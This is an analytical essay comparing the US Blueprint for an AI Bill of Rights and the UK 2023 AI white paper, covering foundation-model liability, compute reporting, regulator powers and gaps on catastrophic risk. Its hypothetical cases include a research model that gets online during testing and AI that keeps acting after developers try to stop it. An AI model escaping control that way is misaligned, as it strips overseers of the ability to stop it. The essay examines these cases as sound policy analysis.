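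Ministers worried that giving developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation. That worry is reasonable for harms that depend on how a model is used. If a bank deploys a general chatbot to give pension advice against the developer's instructions, the bank should be responsible for the result. The worry is less convincing for a fault in the model that affects every product built on it. The UK government had written that legal responsibility should go to whoever could best identify, assess and reduce a risk, and for such a fault this will often be the developer.

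Giving developers too little responsibility can also harm innovation. Some respondents to the 2022 policy paper had suggested rules for foundation models, which larger organisations often build, to reduce smaller companies' liability. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that without such rules, market pressures might push legal and financial risk onto those smaller companies and the public. It thought this would be especially unfortunate for Britain, which was stronger at building applications than underlying models. Lenient rules for model developers could therefore have protected mostly foreign companies at the expense of British ones.

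Ministers concluded that specific regulation of foundation models would be "premature" because it might stifle innovation, discourage companies from adopting AI and distort the British industry. They promised instead that language models would be a core focus of the central monitoring and risk assessment functions. But those functions did not yet exist, and companies were already adding the models to search engines and office software. Uncertainty about what the models could do was a fair reason to avoid detailed rules, but also to make developers give the government more information. The white paper contained one idea for doing this.

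### Reporting large training runs

Ministers suggested that the government could monitor how much compute developers used to train language models. They wrote that compute is much easier to assess and govern than the other main inputs, data and talent. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which someone has to buy or rent, whereas datasets are easy to copy and talent is hard to measure. Monitoring could involve a legal duty to report "models over a certain size".

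The suggestion was vague about what would trigger a report, because a model's size and its training compute are different measures. Ministers proposed no figure for either. Size usually means the number of parameters, while training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A model with half as many parameters as another, trained on four times as much text, therefore takes about twice as much compute, but a threshold based on parameters could miss it.

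The white paper also did not say who would receive the reports or what would happen next. A central risk team could have used them to learn who was training the largest models, but the framework gave nobody the power to stop or change a training run. Reporting would not reveal everyone who had a powerful open-source model, since someone who downloads a finished model has no large training run to report.

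Even so, this was the white paper's only idea for a model-based rule. It had come up in a separate debate about Britain's computing needs, from which ministers cited *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), a submission to a government review of the subject. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and two of the other contributors worked at Anthropic. The submission called growing access to computing power a key driver of recent AI progress and urged the government to manage the risks proactively.

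The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed a fuller version, in which companies would report any training run above a very high threshold and might one day need a licence for it. A voluntary pilot could come first. The government would learn about the highest-stakes projects while the rest of the industry carried on as before. The think tank also wanted companies that sell very large amounts of computing power to verify their customers' identities.

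This version largely answers the worry about stifling innovation, because it would affect so few companies and their first obligation would be to supply information. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, repeated the reporting proposal after the review came out, and one signatory worked at OpenAI, which the proposal would have covered. An employee does not speak for the company, but this support suggests that a reporting duty was at least workable.

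The white paper ended its discussion of foundation models with three consultation questions, open until 21 June 2023. In question F1, ministers asked what challenges language models and open-source models would pose for regulators trying to decide who was legally responsible for an outcome. In F2, they asked whether people agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool that could be considered for governing foundation models. The wording was so cautious that a respondent could agree with it and still oppose any reporting rule. In F3, ministers asked for better ideas.

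### The Foundation Model Taskforce

Ministers' one firm plan for foundation models was the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had announced earlier in 2023 in an update to its main review of foreign, defence and security policy. The government said the Taskforce would help to build Britain's ability to develop and use these models and make sure that the country benefited from them. The white paper's short paragraph on the Taskforce named no chair, gave no budget and did not mention research into the models' dangers.

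The Taskforce was in line with the government's wider spending on AI. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan listed £900 million for a new national AI computing resource and an exascale supercomputer, which would be able to perform a billion billion operations a second and run large AI models. At this stage, ministers saw foundation models mainly as an industry in which they wanted Britain to compete, and they expected regulation to provide the right conditions for it.

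### Regulators without enough power or money

The general design drew criticism almost at once. The legal blog post *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* lists the Public Law Project, the Royal Statistical Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the early critics of its lack of ambition.

One problem was that the ministers' list of principles didn't change what the law allowed regulators to do. The UK government acknowledged in a footnote that a regulator trying to enforce a principle beyond its remit might face a legal challenge. Some regulators had told ministers that they might lack the statutory basis even to consider the principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that regulators might have to ignore a principle that seemed to conflict with their legal duties. Regulators also need access to an AI system's code and data to audit it, and not all of them have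 the power to demand that access.

The proposed duty of due regard would have given regulators a clearer mandate, but no new powers to investigate or punish. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that a regulator could satisfy the duty simply by telling the government that it had considered the principles. The institute wanted a stronger duty, with regular reports to Parliament against set targets. It also wanted regulators to have a common set of powers to examine developers before their products reached the market.

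Money and staff were another weakness. Ministers found gaps in AI expertise at many regulators, which they blamed mainly on difficulty recruiting. They considered a shared pool of experts, but promised no new funding for regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the idea of shared expertise but doubted it would be enough. It compared AI with fields such as civil aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where regulation costs at least tens of millions of pounds a year. Roberts and colleagues noted that government salaries generally could not compete with industry's, and that spreading the work across many regulators made the shortage harder to solve.

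The government was also trying to loosen some of the laws the framework depended on. A data protection bill then before Parliament would have allowed many decisions made entirely by computer that existing law prohibited, if organisations had safeguards in place. Roberts and colleagues objected that the bill would also require the ICO to get government approval for its codes of practice and give it a new duty to consider growth and innovation. It was an odd time to reduce the ICO's independence if it was to be one of the main enforcers of the AI principles.

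Roberts and colleagues acknowledged the design's strengths. Regulators can change guidance much faster than Parliament can change a statute, and they can fit it to their own sectors. The College of Policing, for example, had already issued national guidance on live facial recognition. The EU, by contrast, had to revise its draft law to deal with language models before it had passed. But the researchers added that guidance protects people only as well as the law behind it, so the problem of the regulators' powers remained.

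### Gaps between remits and the lack of redress

Several important uses of AI had no regulator with clear overall responsibility. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed recruitment and employment, parts of education and policing, benefits and tax administration, and much of the private sector, including retail. It asked the law firm AWO to assess three hypothetical cases, assuming that both the white paper's proposals and the data protection bill had taken effect. In the first, an employer used AI to manage workers' shifts. In the second, a lender analysed mortgage applicants' biometric data. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions used a chatbot built on a foundation model to advise people claiming benefits.

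| AWO's question | Managing shifts | Mortgage application | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the law require in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator probably prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | No | Yes | Yes |

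The mortgage applicant has the best protection, because the FCA has strong powers and a free ombudsman service can settle complaints. Even so, the applicant would struggle to find out what the algorithm had done. In the chatbot case, if any regulator acted beforehand, it would probably be the ICO, but AWO thought this very unlikely because the ICO takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. Three imaginary cases can't show how common such gaps are, and a critic of the framework commissioned the analysis. But the cases are ordinary, and the weak protection in employment and public services comes from limits on regulators' powers and resources that the white paper left in place.

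Ministers knew that some risks would fall between regulators. They replied that the central functions would find the gaps, that not every new risk needed a regulatory response, and that Parliament could pass targeted laws if necessary. Their plan to introduce even the modest duty of due regard only "when parliamentary time allows" weakens the last point. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that because parliamentary time was scarce, the government should set some aside immediately for legislation on foundation models. It also wanted mandatory reporting by foundation model developers.

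The UK government acknowledged that its framework would create no new rights or new routes to compensation "at this stage". Regulators would only clarify existing routes, which can be hard to use. For example, someone harmed by shift-management software might have to bring a civil claim, or go to an employment tribunal that could consider only some of the harm. In a survey published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 59% of people in Britain said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were clear procedures for appealing to a human against its decisions.

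The institute proposed an AI ombudsman to help people with complaints that no other body handled. It also asked the government to publish a single statement of the protections people could expect, and suggested the American Blueprint as a possible model. The Blueprint at least addressed the public directly, whereas the joint guidance British ministers had in mind was mainly for businesses.

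## What did the documents leave out about frontier and catastrophic risk?

The main text of the Blueprint never mentions catastrophic risk. The white paper mentions existential risk once, alongside biosecurity, and leaves both to a central monitoring team that ministers had not yet set up. Neither document sets out specific steps for the developers of the most capable models to take against these dangers.

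### What a search of the texts finds

The table shows where eight terms appear in the main text, boxes and appendices of the three documents. It excludes footnotes, endnotes and unrelated uses, such as "international alignment" between countries' rules.

| Term | 2022 policy paper (July 2022) | Blueprint (October 2022) | White paper (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model or language model | "Language model" three times | None | Dozens of uses |
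| General-purpose | Twice, about AI as a whole | None | Once about AI as a whole, twice about foundation models |
| Catastrophic | None | None | None |
| Existential | None | None | Once, in Box 3.2 |
| Biological | None | None | "Biosecurity" once, as a risk; "biologically" once, about new medicines |
| Loss of control | None | None | None |
| Alignment, in the sense of making AI do what people intend | None | None | Once, in paragraph 91 |
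| Compute, as an input to AI | None | None | In paragraph 34, case study 3.9 and question F2 |

Only the white paper came after ChatGPT, by four months, so some of the difference between the columns may simply reflect the date.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights does not discuss frontier or catastrophic risk. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote of automated systems "aligned with democratic values", but it was concerned with civil rights and privacy, not with whether a very capable system would pursue the aims its developers intended.

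Some of the white paper's entries are also less relevant than they look. "Biologically" comes from a passage on drug discovery, where ministers wrote that AI could quickly pick out promising compounds from millions of candidates. They listed this as an opportunity and did not mention that a similar search could find poisons. The word "frontier" appears three times, always in the phrase "frontier researchers", meaning people the government should consult, and not yet in "frontier AI" or "frontier models".

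A word search can also miss an idea expressed in other words, and loss of control is the best example. Both British papers define AI partly by its autonomy, meaning that it can make decisions without a person's continuing control. The white paper adds that autonomy and adaptivity together can make a system's outputs hard to "explain, predict, or control". But it treats this mainly as a legal problem, such as who is liable if an automated triage system gives a patient bad advice. It does not discuss a system that keeps acting after its developers have tried to stop it.

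The largest harms either government described were political. The Blueprint opens with threats to democracy, and British ministers worried that AI-generated disinformation could undermine trust in democratic institutions. The Blueprint also covers electrical grid controls and traffic control systems, and a failure in one of these could kill people, but neither government described AI contributing to deaths on a mass scale.

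### What the white paper said about existential risk

The white paper did mention existential risk. In Box 3.2, the UK government said its central risk team would look for gaps between regulators' remits and also monitor risks that were unlikely but would do enormous damage. Its two examples were AI biosecurity and "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, though ministers did not define it.

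This was only half a sentence in a long document, but it was official policy. The British government had accepted in writing that AI might threaten humanity's existence and that it was some official's job to track this possibility. On the scale of statement, institution and duty, the government had made a statement and promised an institution, but had not created a duty.

Ministers said the central team would draw on experts from industry, universities, regulators and civil society, including computer scientists with a deep understanding of AI. It would also learn from sectors that already manage risk well, for example by studying how they record failures and near misses. That is a sensible model for AI, because a near miss can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. But the team could only record the near misses it heard about, and ministers did not propose requiring developers to report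 them.

In Box 3.2, ministers also warned against doing too much. They wrote that a pro-innovation approach involves "tolerating a certain degree of risk", and that any intervention should be proportionate and consistent with how the rest of the economy deals with risk. This is reasonable for common harms, which a government can count, but harder to apply to rare disasters. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify a lot of regulation in most industries. Yet nothing would happen in almost every year, so a team that relied on recorded harm would conclude that the model was safe.

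The white paper gave no method for weighing catastrophic risks and no evidence for calling them improbable. It is a little unfair to expect either from a consultation document, since such estimates belonged more naturally in the planned risk register. But the public would not have seen even a draft of the register for at least a year.

The white paper's other reference to this research is in paragraph 91, where ministers wrote that developers were "exploring ways to embed alignment theory into their models" and called this an important area of research. A footnote cites an overview of alignment by Conjecture, a London AI company, and a page by Anthropic about making systems safe, so officials had at least come across the field. But the phrase "embed alignment theory" is odd, because developers try to align a model mostly through training, and there was no settled theory to embed. Ministers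 also didn't explain what might happen if developers failed to align their models.

The white paper does not connect Box 3.2 with paragraph 91. Ministers associated existential risk with AGI, which did not yet exist, and associated existing foundation models with false statements, unclear liability and faults that spread to other products. Many alignment researchers worry that foundation models could develop into AGI. If so, the team watching for existential risk and the officials monitoring language models would have needed to study the same systems. Ministers planned for the central risk team to monitor foundation models too, so it could have made the connection itself, but the white paper contained no instruction to do so.

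### The instruction to set aside "hypothetical" risks

Eight months earlier, the government had been more dismissive. In the 2022 policy paper, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said it would ask regulators to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". It repeated the point later, asking them to concentrate on uses of AI that posed "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" and arguing that controls on other uses could stifle innovation.

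This instruction is ambiguous, because a risk can be "hypothetical" either because nobody has a good reason to believe in it or because it hasn't happened yet. Regulators can safely ignore risks of the first kind. But every catastrophe is hypothetical in the second sense until it happens, and some can't be allowed to happen even once. Even a nuclear regulator that waited for "clear evidence of real risk", which the department said should prompt action, would have to act on engineering calculations about accidents that had never occurred.

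The department was writing about how regulators should spend limited time, and it didn't name catastrophic risk among the things to ignore. It also said that the government would need a way of looking ahead to "both immediate and long-term risks", and acknowledged that widespread use of AI might bring future risks that the country had to prepare for. This is compatible with its advice to regulators if they deal with present harms while someone else watches for distant ones, but in July 2022 the department had not decided who would do that.

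The white paper partly answered this question by making central government responsible for monitoring existential risk. It did not repeat the earlier paper's instruction about hypothetical risks, and used the word "hypothetical" only for its own illustrations of what could go wrong. It still treated "real risks" as the proper target of regulation, so the general attitude had not changed much. But existential risk had moved from a category regulators could probably ignore to a list of things the government intended to monitor.

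### Four kinds of omission

The gaps in the documents are of different kinds, and a government would have to fill them in different ways.

None of the three documents discusses the theft of a trained model or a developer losing control of a model during testing.

The white paper treats other dangers, including existential risk, biosecurity and the wider effects of language models, only as things to monitor. Monitoring is useful because it creates a group of officials who know about a problem and can tell ministers when it gets worse. It also lets the government decide in advance when to act. Ministers promised to consult, six to twelve months after publication, on how to evaluate the framework, including "any identified thresholds or triggers" for further intervention. A good trigger could have committed ministers to act on what monitoring found, for example by requiring them to propose legislation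 once a model passed a certain test of biological knowledge, but the white paper itself contains no triggers.

The Blueprint also left national security and defence to separate policies. The British papers did the same for defence, and UK ministers said they would consider exemptions for security regulators. These exclusions covered the use of AI by the armed forces and security agencies, but left in scope the threats that civilian AI poses to national security. A commercial chatbot that helped a terrorist was therefore in scope, although an army's autonomous weapon was a matter for the defence ministry. In her foreword to the white paper, Michelle Donelan listed "an undermining of national security" among AI's risks.

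Both documents also partly excluded computing. The Blueprint did not count "passive computing infrastructure" as an automated system, so it probably did not cover the data centres that train large models. The white paper excluded access to computing power from its framework (paragraph 34), though ministers later raised the idea of monitoring how much of it developers used. These positions are compatible because the government could monitor use without addressing who had access.

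Finally, the documents cover some dangers only in general terms. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights says that nobody should design a system with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility of endangering your safety or the safety of your community". This clearly covers a model that could help to start a pandemic, if its developer could have foreseen the danger. The white paper says that AI's capacity to "autonomously develop new capabilities and functions" could affect safety and security, which fairly describes a problem with frontier models.

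General wording in a statute can cover technologies that nobody foresaw when it was written. If a law requires companies to take reasonable care, for example, judges decide what that means in each new case. But nobody had the job of interpreting the Blueprint, and no court could enforce it. A developer could decide that the Blueprint did not apply to its model, and nobody could overrule that decision. Regulators would have interpreted the British principles, but only within their own remits.

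### How to test the two designs

Four cases show what these gaps would have meant in practice. Each covers whether the system was in scope, who had to act and when, and what would have happened to someone who did nothing. The cases are simplified by assuming that each government did everything it had proposed and passed no other new rules.

The cases test whether the designs of the two documents would have handled problems that their drafters may not have had in mind. They do not measure the drafters' foresight. Few people in government were thinking about stolen models in 2022, and an official could have written a sensible paper about hiring and credit without considering them.

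### A biased hiring tool

The Blueprint describes a real hiring tool, which Amazon scrapped. It learned from the records of a mostly male workforce and marked down applicants whose CVs included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

The Blueprint covers hiring algorithms, so the OSTP's advice to test for discrimination before and after deployment would apply to them. The OSTP also advised reconsidering the use of a tool if nobody could fix its bias. This advice was not legally binding, but discrimination in hiring was already illegal, and federal agencies had begun to explain how the law applied to software. An employer that ignored the advice would have risked a lawsuit under those older laws.

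The white paper works in much the same way. It covers the tool, and regulators' joint guidance would get most of its legal force from the Equality Act 2010, as it would for the fictional Good AI Recruitment Limited. A rejected applicant might well struggle to prove her case, but she could sue the employer under the Act.

Both designs handle this case reasonably well. The harm happens when an employer uses the tool, it affects identifiable people, and Parliament and Congress had banned it decades earlier, so the two governments needed only to explain how existing law applied.

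### A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose chatbot that can give someone with no laboratory training reliable step-by-step help with making a dangerous virus.

The chatbot would probably fall within the Blueprint's scope because it interacts with people and the OSTP counted safety among the critical resources a system might affect. The OSTP also asked developers to consider deliberate misuse and harm to people who never use a system, and to be prepared not to release the system. On a generous reading, this is advice to test a chatbot for biological dangers before launch.

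The Blueprint's testing procedure would not have helped much, however. Its minimum standard is existing human performance, which makes sense for a model that detects sepsis, because a more accurate model is safer. But a chatbot that explained virology work as well as an expert would meet the standard, and its accuracy would make it more dangerous. The developer would need a different test, of what the chatbot could help someone with bad intentions do, and the Blueprint did not describe one.

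The advice to consult experts in the relevant field has a similar weakness. The maker of a sepsis model knows to ask doctors, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single field, so its maker would have to think of asking a biosecurity specialist without prompting from the Blueprint.

A company that did none of this would face no consequences under the Blueprint. Laws against biological weapons apply to the person who makes one, and a prosecution after an attack would come too late for the victims.

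The UK white paper came closer to the problem, since it covered language models and named biosecurity in Box 3.2. Its list of illustrative risks included hackers "with little technical knowledge or skill" using language models to produce phishing campaigns that deliver malicious software. A model could help a biological attacker in the same way, by supplying a skill the attacker lacks, but the white paper described this only for cyberattacks. Its example of a language model causing physical harm was an accident, in which an AI assistant recommends a dangerous activity it has found online and the user is injured trying it.

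No regulator was clearly responsible for the chatbot's maker. The central risk team could only have identified the danger and proposed a remedy. Its draft risk register was not due before the end of March 2024, and any new power would have come later still. The chatbot could have stayed on the market throughout. Under the July 2022 approach, regulators would have had even less reason to act, because the danger would have counted as hypothetical until somebody demonstrated it.

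### Stolen model weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (essentially its parameters) and enough computing power can run the model, and can often remove its safeguards with some further training. A criminal group or hostile state that stole a frontier model's weights would therefore have most of what the developer had spent a great deal of money to create.

The Blueprint's security advice is about personal data. It recommends encryption and access controls to keep people's information from leaking beyond the use they agreed to. Its general language about misuse might cover theft of an AI system, but its main remedy for a system that turns out to be dangerous is to withdraw it or return to an earlier version. That wouldn't work after a theft, because the developer can't switch off the thief's copy.

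The Blueprint's call for outside evaluators to have "unfiltered access to the full system" would have done little to make models easier to steal. The OSTP suggested providing access through programming interfaces, which let outsiders send questions to a model without receiving a copy of it, and it made access subject to security.

The white paper is better on this point. Under its principle of safety, security and robustness, developers should know the security threats at each stage of a system's life and build in resilience to them. Ministers referred regulators to the National Cyber Security Centre's principles for securing machine learning. In an annex, they said they expected guidance to cover limiting access to authorised users and "safeguards against bad actors". A regulator that took this seriously could have told a company to protect its model weights.

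But a regulator could have given security guidance only to the companies it regulated. If a bank ran a licensed copy of a model on its own computers, the Financial Conduct Authority could have issued guidance to the bank on keeping that copy secure. The laboratory that built the model and held the original might have had no regulator except the Information Commissioner's Office, which is concerned with personal data. The original, though the more important target, would then have been subject to weaker security expectations than the bank's copy.

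Ministers also did not propose requiring developers to tell the government about the theft of a model, so the central risk team might have learned of one from the newspapers. Reports on training compute would not have helped much, since a thief, like someone who downloads an open-source model, has no large training run to report. The theft would be a crime, but the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter thieves working for a foreign government.

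### A model that gets online before its release

Nearly all the examples in both documents are products in use, so a reader of either would have found it hard to picture a research model gaining unauthorised internet access while a laboratory was still training and testing it.

It is unclear whether the Blueprint would have applied to a research model, which has no customers and makes no decisions about anyone. The OSTP's test was only whether a system had the potential to affect people meaningfully, and a very capable model with internet access arguably does. The OSTP also expected developers to identify risks before deployment, so a model did not have to be released for the advice to apply.

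The Blueprint assumed, though, that testing was itself harmless. Developers were to test a system to learn whether it would be safe to use, but in this case the danger comes during development, while they are still finding out what the model can do. The Blueprint's advice that test conditions should mirror real use as closely as possible might even have increased the danger. For a model that will eventually browse the web, this advice supports connecting it to the internet during testing, whereas a cautious laboratory would first test it in isolation.

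Independent evaluators would not have caught the problem either, because the OSTP wanted them to see the "deployment-ready version", which comes later. The most useful provision was that responsibility should rest with someone senior enough to respond to incidents promptly and to give enough weight to reducing risk when it conflicted with other goals. A laboratory that followed this advice would at least have had someone who could order a halt.

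The white paper's definitions fit the case better because they covered a model still in the laboratory. The white paper defined the AI life cycle as running from a system's inception to its decommissioning, including research and training, and applied the safety principle to all of it. But the framework regulated AI according to the outcomes it was likely to produce "in particular applications". A laboratory model had no application yet, such as a medical device, a credit-scoring tool or a shopping assistant, so it had no obvious regulator.

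The framework applied to the United Kingdom, and ministers said it would not change how far existing laws reached abroad. British regulators would therefore have gained no new authority over a laboratory in San Francisco, even if its model was about to go on sale in London.

If the laboratory was in Britain, the incident was the sort of near miss that the central risk team wanted to learn from. The team could have studied it and advised ministers if the company chose to report it. If ministers had gone ahead with a legal duty to report large training runs, the government might have learned that the model existed, but not that it had got online. Officials would still have had no power to stop the work, so the laboratory would have decided for itself whether to pause.

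## Did other parts of the two governments discuss catastrophic AI risk at the time?

Officials in both countries had written about catastrophic AI risk before the Blueprint and the white paper appeared. The White House published an assessment of superintelligent AI in 2016, and the British government promised in 2021 to study how to prevent catastrophic risks. American officials also considered AI's role in nuclear command, restricted exports of advanced chips, and advised developers to stop work on systems that posed catastrophic risks. Only that last advice was addressed to the companies building frontier models, and it was voluntary.

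### The White House on superintelligence in 2016

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, set out the Obama administration's view of AI six years before the Blueprint and considered machines more intelligent than people. The director of the OSTP, the office that later published the Blueprint, manages the council, which coordinates science policy between federal agencies. John Holdren, the director at the time, signed the report's cover letter, and OSTP staff contributed to the text.

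Officials considered "general AI", their term for AGI. They wrote that some people expected such a system to design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed humans. In the worst version of this scenario, people lose control of the machines and die out. Officials added that such explosive growth might be unlikely or even impossible.

They concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on more distant ones. This work would build the government's ability to respond if superintelligence turned out to be dangerous, and would be worth doing even if it didn't.

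This was a reasonable position in 2016, but it holds only if every useful measure would make sense even if the fears were unjustified. By 2022 there were some possible exceptions, such as requiring developers to report very large training runs. Testing hiring software for bias does little to prepare a government for a model that escapes its developer's control. The Blueprint also covered only half of what officials had recommended in 2016, because it dealt with present harms and did not mention research on longer-term ones.

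In the cover letter, Holdren and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence by 2036, 20 years away. Yet the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. If they were right, "very unlikely" was too strong for a date only four years earlier. The council called such forecasts highly uncertain, which is a good reason to distrust any particular date, including a late one. It gave examples of past over-optimism, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years.

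The council responded to this uncertainty by watching for milestones. It had asked researchers what would show that general AI might be approaching. Some said a single system would start to handle a much wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the routine cleaning in a household. Others expected one method to replace several specialised ones, or a breakthrough in transfer learning, where a model applies what it learned on one task to others. The council gave the example of a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

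Large language models had arguably reached some of these milestones by the time of the Blueprint. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write verse, often after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. The council had recommended that a federal subcommittee report milestones to senior officials and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. The Blueprint mentions neither milestones nor language models, so any monitoring had no visible effect on it.

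The council also warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, and progress harder to follow. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training compute.

### Nuclear command and engineered pathogens

American security officials had a more concrete idea of how AI might contribute to mass deaths. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as an independent body to advise it and the President. The commission's *The Final Report*, published in March 2021, offered a "strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era".

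The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was concerned above all with competition, especially with China. In a draft from January 2021, it wrote that "America must lead the charge". The draft noted that language models could now write text almost indistinguishable from a person's, but used this as an example of how hard AI is to forecast, since few people would have predicted it five years earlier. The commission treated even reliability as partly a matter of staying competitive. Its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argued that if AI systems were unpredictable, leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them.

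But the commission did discuss catastrophes. Its *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* warned that the government was not prepared to defend the country against AI-enabled threats. The commissioners also thought AI might help someone engineer a more lethal pathogen. This is close to the case of a chatbot that helps a novice make a biological weapon, though they were thinking mainly of hostile states and other adversaries, not of a chatbot sold to the public.

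The catastrophe the commission discussed in most detail was nuclear war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could make American ones safe and lawful. But the commission thought that unchecked use of such weapons around the world could cause unintended escalation. It therefore asked the US government to state publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

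The commission admitted that nobody could verify such promises but argued that they could still help. A country that suspects its rival of automating nuclear launches may feel pressure to do the same so that it can respond as quickly. That pressure is lower if each side has some confidence that the other is holding back. The commission acknowledged that this would not work on a leader who automated launches for another reason, such as trusting machines more than officers to carry out an order. It also wanted AI to help with early warning, for example by combining data from several sensors to rule out false alarms. A president might then make the launch decision personally but base it on a machine's mistake.

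The Pentagon took up the recommendation in its Nuclear Posture Review of 27 October 2022, 23 days after the Blueprint. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The promise partly addressed the early-warning problem because it covered the information that reaches the President. CNAS (2023), a Washington national security think tank, called the commitment a valuable first step but not enough, because it could change with circumstances. The US military felt little need for AI-enabled nuclear weapons partly because it did not see other nuclear powers building them.

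This is probably the clearest example before ChatGPT of an American worry about AI and catastrophe changing declared policy. But the policy applied only to the armed forces, whose use of AI the Blueprint had left to the Pentagon, and did not affect commercial models.

### Chip controls three days after the Blueprint

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced broad limits on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Unlike the Blueprint, these rules were binding, and companies that broke them could face heavy penalties.

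The main performance limits applied to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score was 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the threshold.

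The bureau gave military and human rights reasons for the rules. It said that China used advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to carry out abuses such as mass surveillance. The concern about weapons of mass destruction was that the Chinese state's scientists could use supercomputers to design them for the state. The bureau did not argue that a model might escape its developers' control or teach a terrorist to make a virus, and the rules did not limit how many of the same chips an American laboratory could buy.

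The export controls show that part of the US government already regarded computing power as something it could measure and restrict. But within weeks, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that stayed below the limit by exchanging data at 400 gigabytes a second. That supports the OSTP's worry that technical definitions become outdated quickly, but thresholds can still be useful because a government can revise them when companies find a way around them.

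### A law on global catastrophes, and advice to stop

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, after ChatGPT's release. Its sponsors, Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, had introduced it in June, so it was not a response to ChatGPT. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of risks that could seriously damage human civilisation or cause human extinction.

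The Act does not name AI, but it covers threats from emerging technologies, whether intentional or accidental, alongside dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. AI was one of the main subjects of the assessment that followed, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The Act required federal officials mainly to assess risks and plan for emergencies, and it placed no duties on AI developers.

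NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published on 26 January 2023, came closer than any other American text to telling developers what to do. In a passage on setting priorities, NIST said that if catastrophic risks were present, severe harm was already happening or significant harm was imminent, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the developer could manage the risks well enough.

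NIST's advice covered development as well as deployment, so it would have applied to a research model that gained access to the internet during testing, a case the Blueprint handled badly. A laboratory that followed the advice would have stopped work before it had a product. The advice went further than anything in the white paper, which came out two months later.

But NIST did not define catastrophic risk or describe a test for it, and the framework was voluntary. A developer had to decide for itself whether its model was dangerous enough to stop work on, knowing that stopping might let a competitor overtake it. NIST had no power to require a halt and no process for learning of the danger. The passage is a single sentence in a framework written for organisations of every kind, including the banks and hospitals that Congress and the OSTP had mostly been discussing.

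### Britain's promise to take AGI seriously

The British government had gone further than the American one in its main AI plan. In the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Nadine Dorries, the digital and culture secretary, and Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, signed the foreword. The strategy was official policy because it was a Command Paper, like the white paper eighteen months later.

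Ministers conceded that AGI might sound like science fiction, but wrote that concern about its safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They linked to an *MIT Technology Review* article titled "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They said it was critical to watch how the technology developed and to steer it in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

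They also made the economic and social effects of the "autonomous and adaptive systems that exist today" the government's "first focus". Officials later used these two characteristics, autonomy and adaptivity, to define AI in the 2022 policy paper and the white paper. The regulatory framework therefore used terms from the part of the strategy about existing systems, while ministers treated AGI as a separate, longer-term matter.

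The strategy listed ten actions on governing AI. The first was to publish a white paper on regulation, originally planned for early 2022. The ninth was to coordinate work across government to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", which included checking whether the government had enough technical expertise. The tenth was to work with defence and security officials and leading researchers on anticipating and preventing catastrophic risks. In a separate timetable, ministers promised that within six months they would set up "horizon scanning" of AI safety, a regular search for new developments.

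The UK government published its first progress report ten months later, on 18 July 2022, the same day as the policy paper. The table compares several of the promises with the progress recorded in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022) action plan.

| Promise in September 2021 | Progress reported in July 2022 |
|---|---|
| White paper on regulating AI | Policy paper published; white paper to follow towards the end of the year |
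| Plan for a market in checking and auditing AI | Published |
| Hub to coordinate work on technical standards | Pilot announced |
| Statement of how the Ministry of Defence will use AI | Published |
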